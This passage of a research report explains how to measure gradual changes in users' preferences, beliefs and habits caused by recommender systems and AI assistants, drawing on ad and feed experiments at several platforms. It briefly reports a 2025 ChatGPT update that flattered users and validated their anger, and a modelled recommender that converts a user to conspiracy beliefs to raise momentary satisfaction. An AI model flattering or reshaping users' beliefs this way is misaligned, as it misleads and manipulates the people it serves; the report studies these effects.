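# Measuring slow changes in users' preferences, beliefs and habits caused by AI systems

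## What slow change is and why ordinary tests miss it

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer a person in conversation. Many people use one or the other most days for years, and each use may change them a little. It may strengthen their taste for one kind of video, make them more confident in a political claim, or make them quicker to ask the assistant for help with an awkward email. Drift is a gradual change in a person's preferences, beliefs or habits over many uses of a system.

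Measuring drift requires detecting a change too small to notice in any single week, then working out how much of it the system caused, because people also change as they age, switch jobs or follow the news. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a write-up of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, puts the number of product experiments at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for a platform with over 10 million monthly users. Most of those experiments are poorly suited to finding drift.

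### Preferences, beliefs and habits as things to measure

A preference is a tendency to favour one thing over another. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from choices, such as what a person clicks, finishes, buys or skips. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user in the model has hidden preferences and picks an item from a short list, and the researcher sees only the list and the pick. To infer preferences from picks, the researcher has to assume something about how people choose, and a wrong assumption can give wrong preferences. The researcher also has to know what was on the list, since someone who watches only football may have been offered little else.

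Some preferences last longer than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A late-night click is decent evidence of what someone wants at that moment, but poor evidence of their values. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure values.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. Researchers usually measure beliefs with survey items, such as rating agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Survey answers are easy to compare over time, but the survey itself can affect them. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which the wording and order of questions changed the answers, and they treat asking a question as an intervention in its own right. A study that asks people the same question every week for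 a year may shift their beliefs slightly just by asking.

A habit is behaviour that has become automatic through repetition in a stable setting. Usage records, the logs of what people did on a site or app, show the repetition but not whether it is automatic. Someone who opens an assistant at nine every morning may do it without thinking, or because an employer requires it. Questionnaires such as the Self-Report Habit Index try to measure automaticity by asking people about their own behaviour. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) used this index to compare studies of health habits.

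### Induced shift and natural trajectory

Suppose a person's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 in January to 58 in November, during ten months of using a video app. There was an election in that period, so the score might have risen without the app. If it would have reached 56 anyway, the app added 2 points. If it would have reached 61, the app left the person's interest 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though the score rose.

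The natural trajectory is the path the person would have followed without the system's influence. The induced shift is the gap between that path and the person's actual state. Write S(t) for the state at time t with the system and N(t) for the natural trajectory, and let both start from the same point, so that S(0) = N(0). Then:

before-and-after change = S(t) − S(0) = [S(t) − N(t)] + [N(t) − N(0)]

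The first bracket is the induced shift. The second is the change that ageing, news, season and circumstance would have caused anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. The second bracket is rarely zero. Kanwal and Tran point to adolescents, who give unusual weight to novelty and peer approval, and to older adults, who increasingly favour close relationships. Hunger or a shortage of money can change what a person wants much faster than ageing does.

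People often take up a new tool at an unusual moment, so regression to the mean can easily be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Someone who starts talking to an AI companion in the loneliest week of the year will probably feel less lonely a month later whatever the companion does, because more ordinary weeks tend to follow extreme ones. A change in the user can also cause the AI use, rather than result from it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may contribute to the isolation, the isolation may drive the use, or both.

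No one can observe a user's natural trajectory, because the same person cannot both use and not use the app during the same year. Researchers can get around this for groups by randomly assigning people to have the system or not, or to have one version or another. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which describes testing at Microsoft, explains that season, news and competitors' moves then affect both groups equally. The difference between the groups estimates the average induced shift, but not the shift in any one person.

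The standard experiment in industry is the A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product. A holdout keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version, or without a feature, long after everyone else has switched. It measures the shift relative to the old version, not relative to having no system at all.

Researchers often report such differences in standard deviations (SDs) so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. The SD measures how much scores vary between people. If scores on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20 points, a change of 0.1 SD is 2 points.

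Suppose a system moves its users 0.01 SD a week away from their natural trajectory. On that scale this is a fifth of a point, which no user would notice. After two weeks the induced shift is 0.02 SD. After 52 weeks, if every week adds the same amount, it is 0.52 SD, or about 10 points. A person who began in the middle of the population would now score higher than roughly 70% of people did at the start, assuming scores follow a bell curve. This is a large shift, given that programmes designed to build health habits raised habit scores by 0.69 SD on average in the studies that Singh and colleagues pooled.

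### The yardstick that moves

A per-episode metric is a score from one session or conversation, such as a click, a star rating or the success of a task. It can stay flat for a year while the user changes, because by session 200 the user may be rating by different standards than in session 1.

As an example, the table shows how an invented viewer would rate a typical film of each type, out of 5, in each month, whether or not the service shows one that month.

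| Type of film | January rating | Share of January viewing | December rating | Share of December viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 4.4 | 20% | 4.2 | 100% |
| Comedy | 4.3 | 20% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Documentary | 4.2 | 20% | 2.6 | 0% |
| History | 4.1 | 20% | 2.2 | 0% |
| Travel | 4.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 0% |
| **Average satisfaction** | **4.2** | | **4.2** | |

The service's dashboard accurately reports an average rating of 4.2 in both January and December. But if the service showed January's mix of films again in December, the average would be 2.8. The viewer has lost four of five tastes, and the ratings don't reflect this because the service no longer shows the films that would reveal it.

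Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a simulation. They trained a recommender to maximize long-term engagement, then scored the items its simulated users picked. The total was 7.49 when judged by the users' preferences at the time of each pick, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with. The simulation shows that such a gap can arise, but not how large it is on any real platform. An engagement score doesn't penalize the change itself, so a system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and continue to score well.

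Survey answers have a related weakness, which health researchers call response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After experiencing renal colic, the patient can imagine worse pain than before and rates the same back pain at 3. In the 1979 study that named the phenomenon, people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although they described the course as beneficial in interviews. The researchers explained that participants had changed their standard for dogmatism. One remedy is to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier selves again by their current standard, but this relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved tend to remember their past as worse than it was.

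Studies of AI users face the same ambiguity. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a two-week study of people using language models, could not fully separate better judgement from changed expectations as reasons why participants revised their preferences.

Scoring each session separately also loses information about timing. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who raises signs of depression ten times in one conversation, perhaps out of curiosity, with one who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the second pattern may be far more worrying. Averaging over current users leaves out everyone who quit. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) illustrates how clicks per active user can look unchanged in the long term while total engagement falls because people are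 leaving.

### Why a short A/B test misses drift

Sigerson and colleagues report that platform experiments typically last between three days and three months. In the public evidence they collected from 13 organizations, most tests end within two weeks. Randomization keeps seasonal changes and news from biasing the comparison between groups, but a test can still end before a slow change is large enough to detect.

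In the imaginary case, the shift after two weeks is 0.02 SD, about a twenty-sixth of the shift after a year, and a test needs very large groups to detect an effect that small. Habits in particular take time to form. In the few studies that timed them, Singh and colleagues found medians of 59 and 66 days for a health habit to form, with individuals ranging from 4 to 335 days. Scrolling differs from health habits such as flossing and stretching, and an app built for easy repetition may well form habits faster, but two weeks looks short compared with those medians.

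On real platforms, some effects have reversed after an ordinary-length test would have ended. Facebook ranked the feeds of a random group of users with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and similar low-quality material. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In another Facebook experiment, which sent users only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was above the control group's after a year.

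The workshop participants mostly agreed that reversals like these are rare, and that published examples make them look more common than they are because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This is good evidence about launch decisions but much weaker evidence about drift, because the comparison stops at two months rather than a year, and because effects of 0.02 SD and 0.52 SD have the same direction despite their very different sizes.

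A longer test would still miss drift that happened before it began, because both groups share that drift. Suppose everyone has already used the app for a year and drifted by 0.52 SD. The company now gives half of them a new version that causes no further drift. Two weeks later, the old-version group has drifted by 0.54 SD in total and the new-version group by 0.52 SD. The measured difference is only 0.02 SD, because the 0.52 SD from before the test cancels out.

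Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, two personalized and one not, for five days of conversations about relationships. Several perceptions of the AI, including how close people felt to it, changed over that time in all three groups. The paper attributes these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But every participant talked to a chatbot and filled in the same daily questionnaire, so comparing the groups can show only what personalization added, not what exposure did.

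Old habits can also distort the early results of a test. When Microsoft swapped the Outlook.com button on its news homepage for one that opened the Mail app, clicks on the button rose 28%. The gap between users with the new button and those with the old one then shrank rapidly day by day, and Microsoft stopped the test midway. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that users first clicked out of habit, expecting Outlook, and that the gap shrank as they learned the button had changed.

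Finally, a test of any length can reveal only the outcomes it records. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Before launch, the company had run A/B tests on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the tests "didn't have the right signals", and an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The tests missed a fault in the model's behaviour, which is easier to check than a user's beliefs. Neither post reports any measurement of whether users themselves had changed.

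The same gap limits what we can conclude from the workshop's reassuring findings. The workshop's standard problem was to predict daily active users six months ahead from clicks, likes and return visits in the first week. A platform can make that forecast accurately without learning anything about what its users have come to believe.

### Small effects do not always add up

The figure of 0.52 SD after a year assumes that week 50 adds as much as week 1. If the system still pushes by 0.01 SD each week, but a tenth of the accumulated shift also wears off every week, the total after a year is 0.10 SD, a fifth of the earlier figure, and it has stopped growing. After two weeks, however, the total is 0.019 SD, which no realistic test could distinguish from the 0.020 SD expected if nothing wears off. Two weeks of data therefore cannot show whether the shift will keep growing or level off.

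Arguments that small effects add up over time often start with a baseball example. The psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that the result of a single turn at bat correlates only 0.056 with a player's season batting average. *Meaningful Associations Redux* cites this as a tiny effect that matters because it accumulates over a season. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, argue that Abelson's assumptions are very restrictive and that psychological research is unlikely to meet them. In their analysis, long-term effects can be smaller than those at a single moment even if people do not get used to the influence, and smaller still if they do.

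Some measured effects grow over time and others shrink. When YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page, the gain in daily viewers grew over more than four months. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily users by 7% soon after launch but by 2.5% in the long run. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, a 2020 meta-analysis of video games and aggressive behaviour, found smaller effects with longer follow-up. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found in an experiment that conversation with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities. Linear accumulation is therefore best treated as one scenario among several, and telling them apart requires long measurement.

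### Change and harm

A shift caused by an AI system is not necessarily harmful, so a method that counted every shift as harm would be measuring the wrong thing. Li and colleagues point out that people ask for advice in order to change what they think or do, and that a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Extended dialogues with language models have durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, with wide approval.

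The person's own judgment can't always settle whether a change is acceptable, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob would now hate this, so the first exposure counts as −100. Once he becomes a believer, each further exposure is worth +100 to him. If the system maximizes the sum of his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the best policy over any stretch longer than two steps is to convert him and keep exposing him. The original Bob would call this manipulation, but the converted Bob would defend it. The same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, so they aren't enough to determine which Bob should judge.

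For that reason, Li and colleagues want researchers who assess harm to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. The outcome might be a false belief, lost sleep or fewer friends. Choosing it is a value judgement, which is open to argument, and researchers can estimate an induced shift correctly without making that judgement.

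## Long-running platform experiments: advertising on Pandora and Google

Companies have more reason to run long tests on advertising than on most product changes. An extra ad earns money the same day, but if people respond by listening less or learning to ignore ads, the lost revenue may take months to appear. Advertising experiments therefore provide some of the best evidence on how slowly users respond to a system. Google's ads engineers also developed ways to separate lasting changes in users from their immediate reactions to a product.

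### Twenty-one months of audio ads

Pandora is an American music-streaming service whose free version interrupts the music with audio ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, it played different numbers of ads to randomly chosen groups of listeners, keeping each listener in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which first circulated in 2018.

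Pandora randomly assigned 1% of listeners to each of nine groups, one for every combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% stayed on the usual setting of four breaks an hour with an average of 1.5 ads each. New listeners were assigned the same way, and the analysis covers about 34.4 million people.

The heaviest setting was meant to have four times as many ads as the lightest, but the two groups heard 5.0 and 2.7 ads an hour, because Pandora changed only its mobile apps and often had no suitable ad for a slot. Goli and colleagues therefore related each group's listening to the average number of ads it heard. They ignored differences between people within a group, which randomization had not created.

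Each additional ad per hour cut listening in the final month by 2.1% and the number of days on which people listened by 1.9%. It also raised the share of people paying for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points. People mostly responded by listening on fewer days or leaving Pandora. About 18% of the lost hours came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The main analysis counted people who had left as listening for zero hours. An average over active listeners would have missed the 40% of the loss that came from people who no longer listened.

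The effect grew for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by around 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end. One extra ad an hour was an increase of about 28%, which implies a loss of roughly 0.6% of listening at the early rate, compared with an eventual loss of about 2%. A test of a month or two would have correctly shown that more ads reduce listening, but Goli and colleagues conclude that it could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

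How long an experiment needs to run depends on the outcome it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months.

Goli and colleagues also checked what Pandora would have concluded without an experiment, by comparing listeners in the control group who happened to hear more or fewer ads. The simple comparison suggested that an extra ad per hour reduced listening by 3.5%. Adjusting for age, ZIP code and earlier behaviour raised the estimate to 6.3%, three times the experimental figure. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad in a day, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. Heavy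 listening therefore reduced the number of ads, and the statistical controls did not correct for this.

Randomization makes it fairly certain that the ads caused the growing gap at Pandora, but it is less clear what changed in the listeners. Goli and colleagues think that people gradually noticed the worse service and adjusted their habits, which would be drift. However, the gap would also grow if a few more people quit each month and few returned, even if nobody who stayed had changed. The groups were also still hearing different numbers of ads in the final month, so the gap combines a reaction to current ads with any lasting effect of the previous 20 months. One way to separate these is to return everyone to the same number of ads and measure the gap again.

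### How Google measured ads blindness

Google did this on its search page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured "ads blindness", a learned tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". Their first method has three stages:

1. Both groups see the usual page, version A. Their click rates should match, which checks the randomization.
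2. For several months, one group sees version B, which might have more ads, while the other stays on A.
3. Both groups see version A again. This is the post-period.

Suppose both groups click on 3.0% of ads in the first stage. In the second stage, the group on version B clicks on 2.6%. That drop is hard to interpret because the extra ads may be less relevant. In the post-period, the same group clicks on 2.8% and the control group on 3.0%. Both groups now see the same page, so the gap of 0.2 percentage points must come from the earlier months on B. This gap is a direct estimate of user learning, a lasting change in how people respond to a product because of their past exposure to it.

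Hohnhold and colleagues had considered a statistical correction instead. But the immediate effect of B was usually much larger than the learned effect, and it varied with the season and with other changes to the search system. They found it "basically impossible" to model this variation well enough.

A post-period gives results only after the treatment has ended, while the second method gives a reading every day. Each morning, Google drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw version A, and showed them B for that day only. On day 60, the company could compare people who had seen B for 60 days with people seeing it almost for the first time. Both groups saw the same version on the same date, so neither the season nor the version could explain a difference between them.

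Across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first, then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the shift to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. In response to these studies, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say had a positive effect on both users and the business.

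Both methods have weaknesses. Google identified users by cookies, small files that identify a browser, and people who delete their cookies can end up in a different group. People may also click out of curiosity when they first see a page, and the daily comparison counts the fading of that curiosity as learning. The treatments usually lasted about three months, and Sigerson and colleagues quote Google's observation that the learned effects of mobile ads were still increasing after many weeks.

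On a personalized feed, returning both groups to the same algorithm does not give them the same options, because the algorithm has learned from their different histories. A gap between the groups in the post-period might therefore reflect changed tastes or only different recommendations.

### Microsoft's estimator for ordinary tests

Google's designs need extra groups of users and some planning. Sadeghi and colleagues wanted to estimate user learning from the two groups that every A/B test already has. Their estimator covers novelty effects, where interest in something new fades, and primacy effects, where engagement grows as people adopt it.

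Let T(t) be the average outcome in the treatment group in week t, and C(t) the average in the control group. The estimate of user learning by week t is:

learning(t) = [T(t) − T(1)] − [C(t) − C(1)]

This is a difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in the other. The table gives invented figures for weekly clicks per user after a company redesigns a button.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
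|---|---|---|---|
| New button | 12.0 | 11.6 | −0.4 |
| Old button | 10.0 | 11.0 | +1.0 |
| **Difference** | **2.0** | **0.6** | **−1.4** |

Clicks on the new button fell by 0.4, while clicks on the old button rose by 1.0 over the same weeks, perhaps because of a holiday. Without learning, clicks on the new button should have risen by 1.0 too. The estimate of learning is therefore −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4, so most of the initial advantage of 2.0 clicks was novelty.

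This estimator assumes that no learning has happened in week 1, that the season adds the same amount to both groups, and that the effect of the new version changes over time only because users learn. If the new button is especially useful during holidays, the estimator will count that extra benefit as learning. Google's daily comparison avoids this error because both of its groups see the new version on the same day. The estimator also assumes that users drop out of the data at similar rates in the two groups and do not influence each other.

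In return, it is more precise, because it does not split users into many small cohorts. In a simulated 14-day test, its standard error for the size of the learning effect was 0.049, compared with 0.105 for a design that started a new cohort each day.

The paper's estimator can show that an effect is changing but not why, so its results are easy to over-interpret. In one of the paper's examples, a Microsoft application showed half of its users a special page about new features the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in that group over the first three days. By the third week the gap was 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of user learning was statistically significant in the first week, but the special page appeared only once, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

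### Why many long holdouts teach little

A company that doubts such estimates can keep a holdout running. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe this practice at LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. After a launch, teams sometimes kept around 5% of users on the old version, usually for over a month. They write that teams eventually ended most of these holdouts without learning anything from them. They give no count, so this is a judgement from experience, but their explanation, that teams had started holdouts by default with no particular question in mind, is believable.

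Xu and colleagues recommend a holdout when a team has strong reason to expect users to respond differently over time. This can happen when users' early reaction to a feature is long-lasting, as with LinkedIn's recommendations of people to connect with, or when users take time to discover a feature. They also recommend holdouts when a launch has a big effect on a main business metric, because the company will build that effect into its financial forecasts.

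Long tests were still the exception by 2026. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some single-feature experiments for three months or more, including Airbnb, whose pricing tests typically last four months. Because holdouts are expensive to maintain, companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. The new version also keeps changing while the holdout runs, so the final gap reflects a series of updates. This is a nuisance for product teams, but the combined effect is closer to what researchers studying drift want to know, since users experience all the updates together. The workshop deliberately excluded methods for measuring such combined effects from its scope.

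### Predicting the long run from the first weeks

Most platforms predict long-run effects instead of waiting to measure them. The standard tool is the surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed. The analyst takes old records of users followed for, say, a year and fits a model that predicts the one-year outcome from the first two weeks of behaviour. The company then runs a new two-week experiment and uses the model to predict each participant's one-year outcome. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

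The index is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the expected long-run outcome Y given the short-run measures S and what the company knew about the user beforehand, X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind it. Assignment in the new experiment must be as good as random. The relationship between S and Y must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment (comparability). Once S and X are known, the version a person received must not help predict Y (surrogacy).

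Drift breaks the surrogacy assumption. Two similar people may have identical logs for their first two weeks, even though one uses the old feed and the other uses a new feed that slowly shifts its users' beliefs. The index predicts the same outcome for both, even if the second person stays on the new feed for another 50 weeks and keeps drifting. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) identifies continued exposure as a common reason surrogacy fails, and Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service violates the classical assumption by definition.

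A surrogate index can even get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement overall but lowers long-term retention. One cause is hidden traits. For example, people with plenty of free time use an app heavily and also tend to stay, so past data overstate how much extra use causes people to stay. An index can also mislead when a team directly prompts the short-term behavior it measures. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

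Hartog and colleagues predict an experiment's long-run effect from past experiments instead of past users. They take the daily effects from the early part of a new experiment, find earlier experiments that began in a similar way, and use their later results to predict the new one's. They tried this on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The method avoids assuming that treated and untreated users follow the same path after the experiment ends, but it needs a large stock of finished long experiments, which few platforms have. At DoorDash, they also predicted only as far as day 55, using the first 20 days. At Pandora, the effect on listening was still growing many months after day 55.

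Drift in beliefs poses a more basic difficulty, because a model can't learn to use early clicks to predict people's beliefs a year later unless somebody has measured beliefs after a year. Even for outcomes that platforms already record, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

### What the companies measured

A Facebook experiment went somewhat further than the Pandora and Google studies, which recorded listening, subscriptions and clicks. Since 2013 the company has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, almost entirely free of ads. It assigns users to this group when they open their accounts, so unlike most tests, the experiment includes the effects of ads from the first day.

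Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, surveyed 53,166 people from the ad-free group and the group that saw ads (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). They offered each person a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of the offers would be carried out. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median price for giving it up was similar, at $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study would usually have found, was $3.18. An analyst with only the time logs might have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably less valuable to its users.

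The survey covered only people who were still active, so it would have missed anyone whom ads had already driven away. It also measured what Facebook was worth to people, rather than what they believed or how they felt. Companies seldom measure beliefs or feelings in their long experiments, but Facebook's example suggests that adding a questionnaire is easier than maintaining the experiment, since the survey took two weeks and the random assignment had been running for nine years.

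## Separating changed tastes from changed menus on YouTube

YouTube personalizes its pages, so researchers cannot return everyone to the same page as Google did with its searchers. If someone watches more political commentary every month, their taste for it may have grown, YouTube may be showing them more of it, or both. Researchers cannot use click records alone to separate a change in taste from a change in the choice set, which is the set of options a system shows a person.

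### How the menu affects clicks

Researchers often model choices with the multinomial logit. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give the general form, in which the chance of picking item i from choice set C is:

P(i | C) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), where the sum covers every item j in C

The utility uᵢ stands for how much the person likes item i. The sum includes every item on the menu, so adding an attractive one lowers the chance of picking any of the others.

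Suppose a user likes videos of type A and type B equally. In January the homepage shows two A videos and eight B videos. All ten have the same utility, so each has a 10% chance of being clicked, and 20% of the user's clicks go to A. By December the homepage shows eight A videos and two B videos, and 80% of the clicks go to A, even though the user's taste has not changed.

If the platform has recorded the menus, a researcher can correct for them. With n(A) videos of one type and n(B) of the other, the formula gives:

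clicks on A / clicks on B = [n(A) / n(B)] × exp(u(A) − u(B))

Dividing the click ratio by the menu ratio leaves the last term, the user's relative taste for A. The table adds two other possible outcomes for December.

| | Menu | Clicks on A | Click ratio | Menu ratio | Relative taste for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 A, 8 B | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| December, same taste | 8 A, 2 B | 80% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
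| December, stronger taste | 8 A, 2 B | 90% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| December, weaker taste | 8 A, 2 B | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

In the last row the user has largely gone off A, although A's share of clicks has risen from 20% to 50%.

This correction assumes that the user considered all ten videos and that the appeal of each one doesn't depend on the others. The second assumption is often false. People tend to choose a medium-priced bottle of wine, for example, so adding an expensive bottle to the list can change which one they want.

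When the system picks menus to suit users' tastes, pooling many users creates another problem, which Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set confounding. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog as a pet 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the menu changes neither group's chance of choosing a dog, but dog people are offered the fish three times out of four and cat people only one time in four. In the pooled data, people therefore choose a dog 70% of the time with a fish on the menu and 50% without one. The true average across the whole population is 62.5% in both cases.

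A changed menu can also look like a new habit. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which users' viewing remained different after a campaign ended, but the recommender had also adjusted their feeds. Among users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity content, the share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by 1.1% to 1.7% relative to the control group. The paper argues that this makes explanations based purely on users, such as habit, less plausible. Evidence about the feed can't rule out that tastes changed too.

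### Bots that replay real histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to compare what people watched with what YouTube would have recommended. They drew sequences of 120 watched videos from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For the main experiment, they selected 125 of these histories, 32 from mostly centrist viewers and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who accounted for about 1% of all the histories.

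Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos of a history, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others ignored the person and followed a rule:

- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 sidebar videos.
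- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 homepage videos.

The gap between the control bot and a rule-following bot estimates how the person's own choices differed from passively accepting recommendations. Comparing the rule-following bots with each other shows how the sidebar differs from the homepage.

The researchers gave each channel a partisan score, with higher values further to the right and a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. The control bots watched videos that were more partisan than those watched by the bots that followed recommendations. In a regression that accounted for each user's earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for the random sidebar, or about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations. Each far-right video in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. The gap stayed the same size over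 the 60 videos.

These results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube leads far-right viewers further and further right if they keep accepting its recommendations. They are weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences. The real users had been using YouTube before the recorded histories began, and its recommendations may have helped form the tastes they brought to the experiment. The experiment would count any such shift as the user's own preference, because the control bot replays the viewing that resulted from it. The bots also can't show how watching changes a viewer, because they have no tastes to change and follow the same rule after 60 far-right videos as before.

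Bots are better suited to measuring how the menu responds to behaviour. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Within roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar resembled one for a viewer with no far-right history. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. Starting with a longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage's adjustment further but made no difference to the sidebar. A person whose tastes have just changed will therefore keep choosing from a partly outdated menu for a while, so their clicks may understate the change.

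The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not rule out that a slower experiment would give different results. They also tested YouTube only in early 2023, after a 2019 algorithm change meant to reduce the spread of borderline content. Such findings can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier bot studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the bots behaved, such as which topics they pretended to like, also affected the results.

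### Human viewers and altered recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments that tested whether recommendations change people, using 8,883 American participants and a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube. The first experiment used videos about gun control, and the other three used videos about the minimum wage.

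In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey, returned about a week later and watched an opening video. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates got a random one. After each video, participants chose the next from four of YouTube's real recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. One group got balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue. The other got slanted menus, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposite side. Participants took a second survey immediately afterwards.

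The slanted menus led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than balanced menus did, and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Somebody clicking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. With slanted menus, a random clicker stays on the side of the opening video 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth, for an average of about 62%, compared with 50% for balanced menus. The shift in viewing was no larger than the menus alone could produce. Tastes also affected choices, since liberals and conservatives in every group picked their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

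Almost all the effects of slanted menus on policy attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The minimum detectable effects were between 0.02 and 0.04. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of respondents moving one step on every five-point question. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same, and this made no detectable difference to their attitudes.

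Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group. An attitude shift of 0.002 per session would have been far too small for them to detect, but 50 such shifts would add up to 0.10 if none wore off. They also had trouble recruiting enough people for such long sessions, and suspect that controlled experiments may never find effects much smaller than the ones they could detect. For studying slow drift, the experiments are most useful for showing that viewing can change noticeably while attitudes barely change.

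### Recording menus and reweighting clicks

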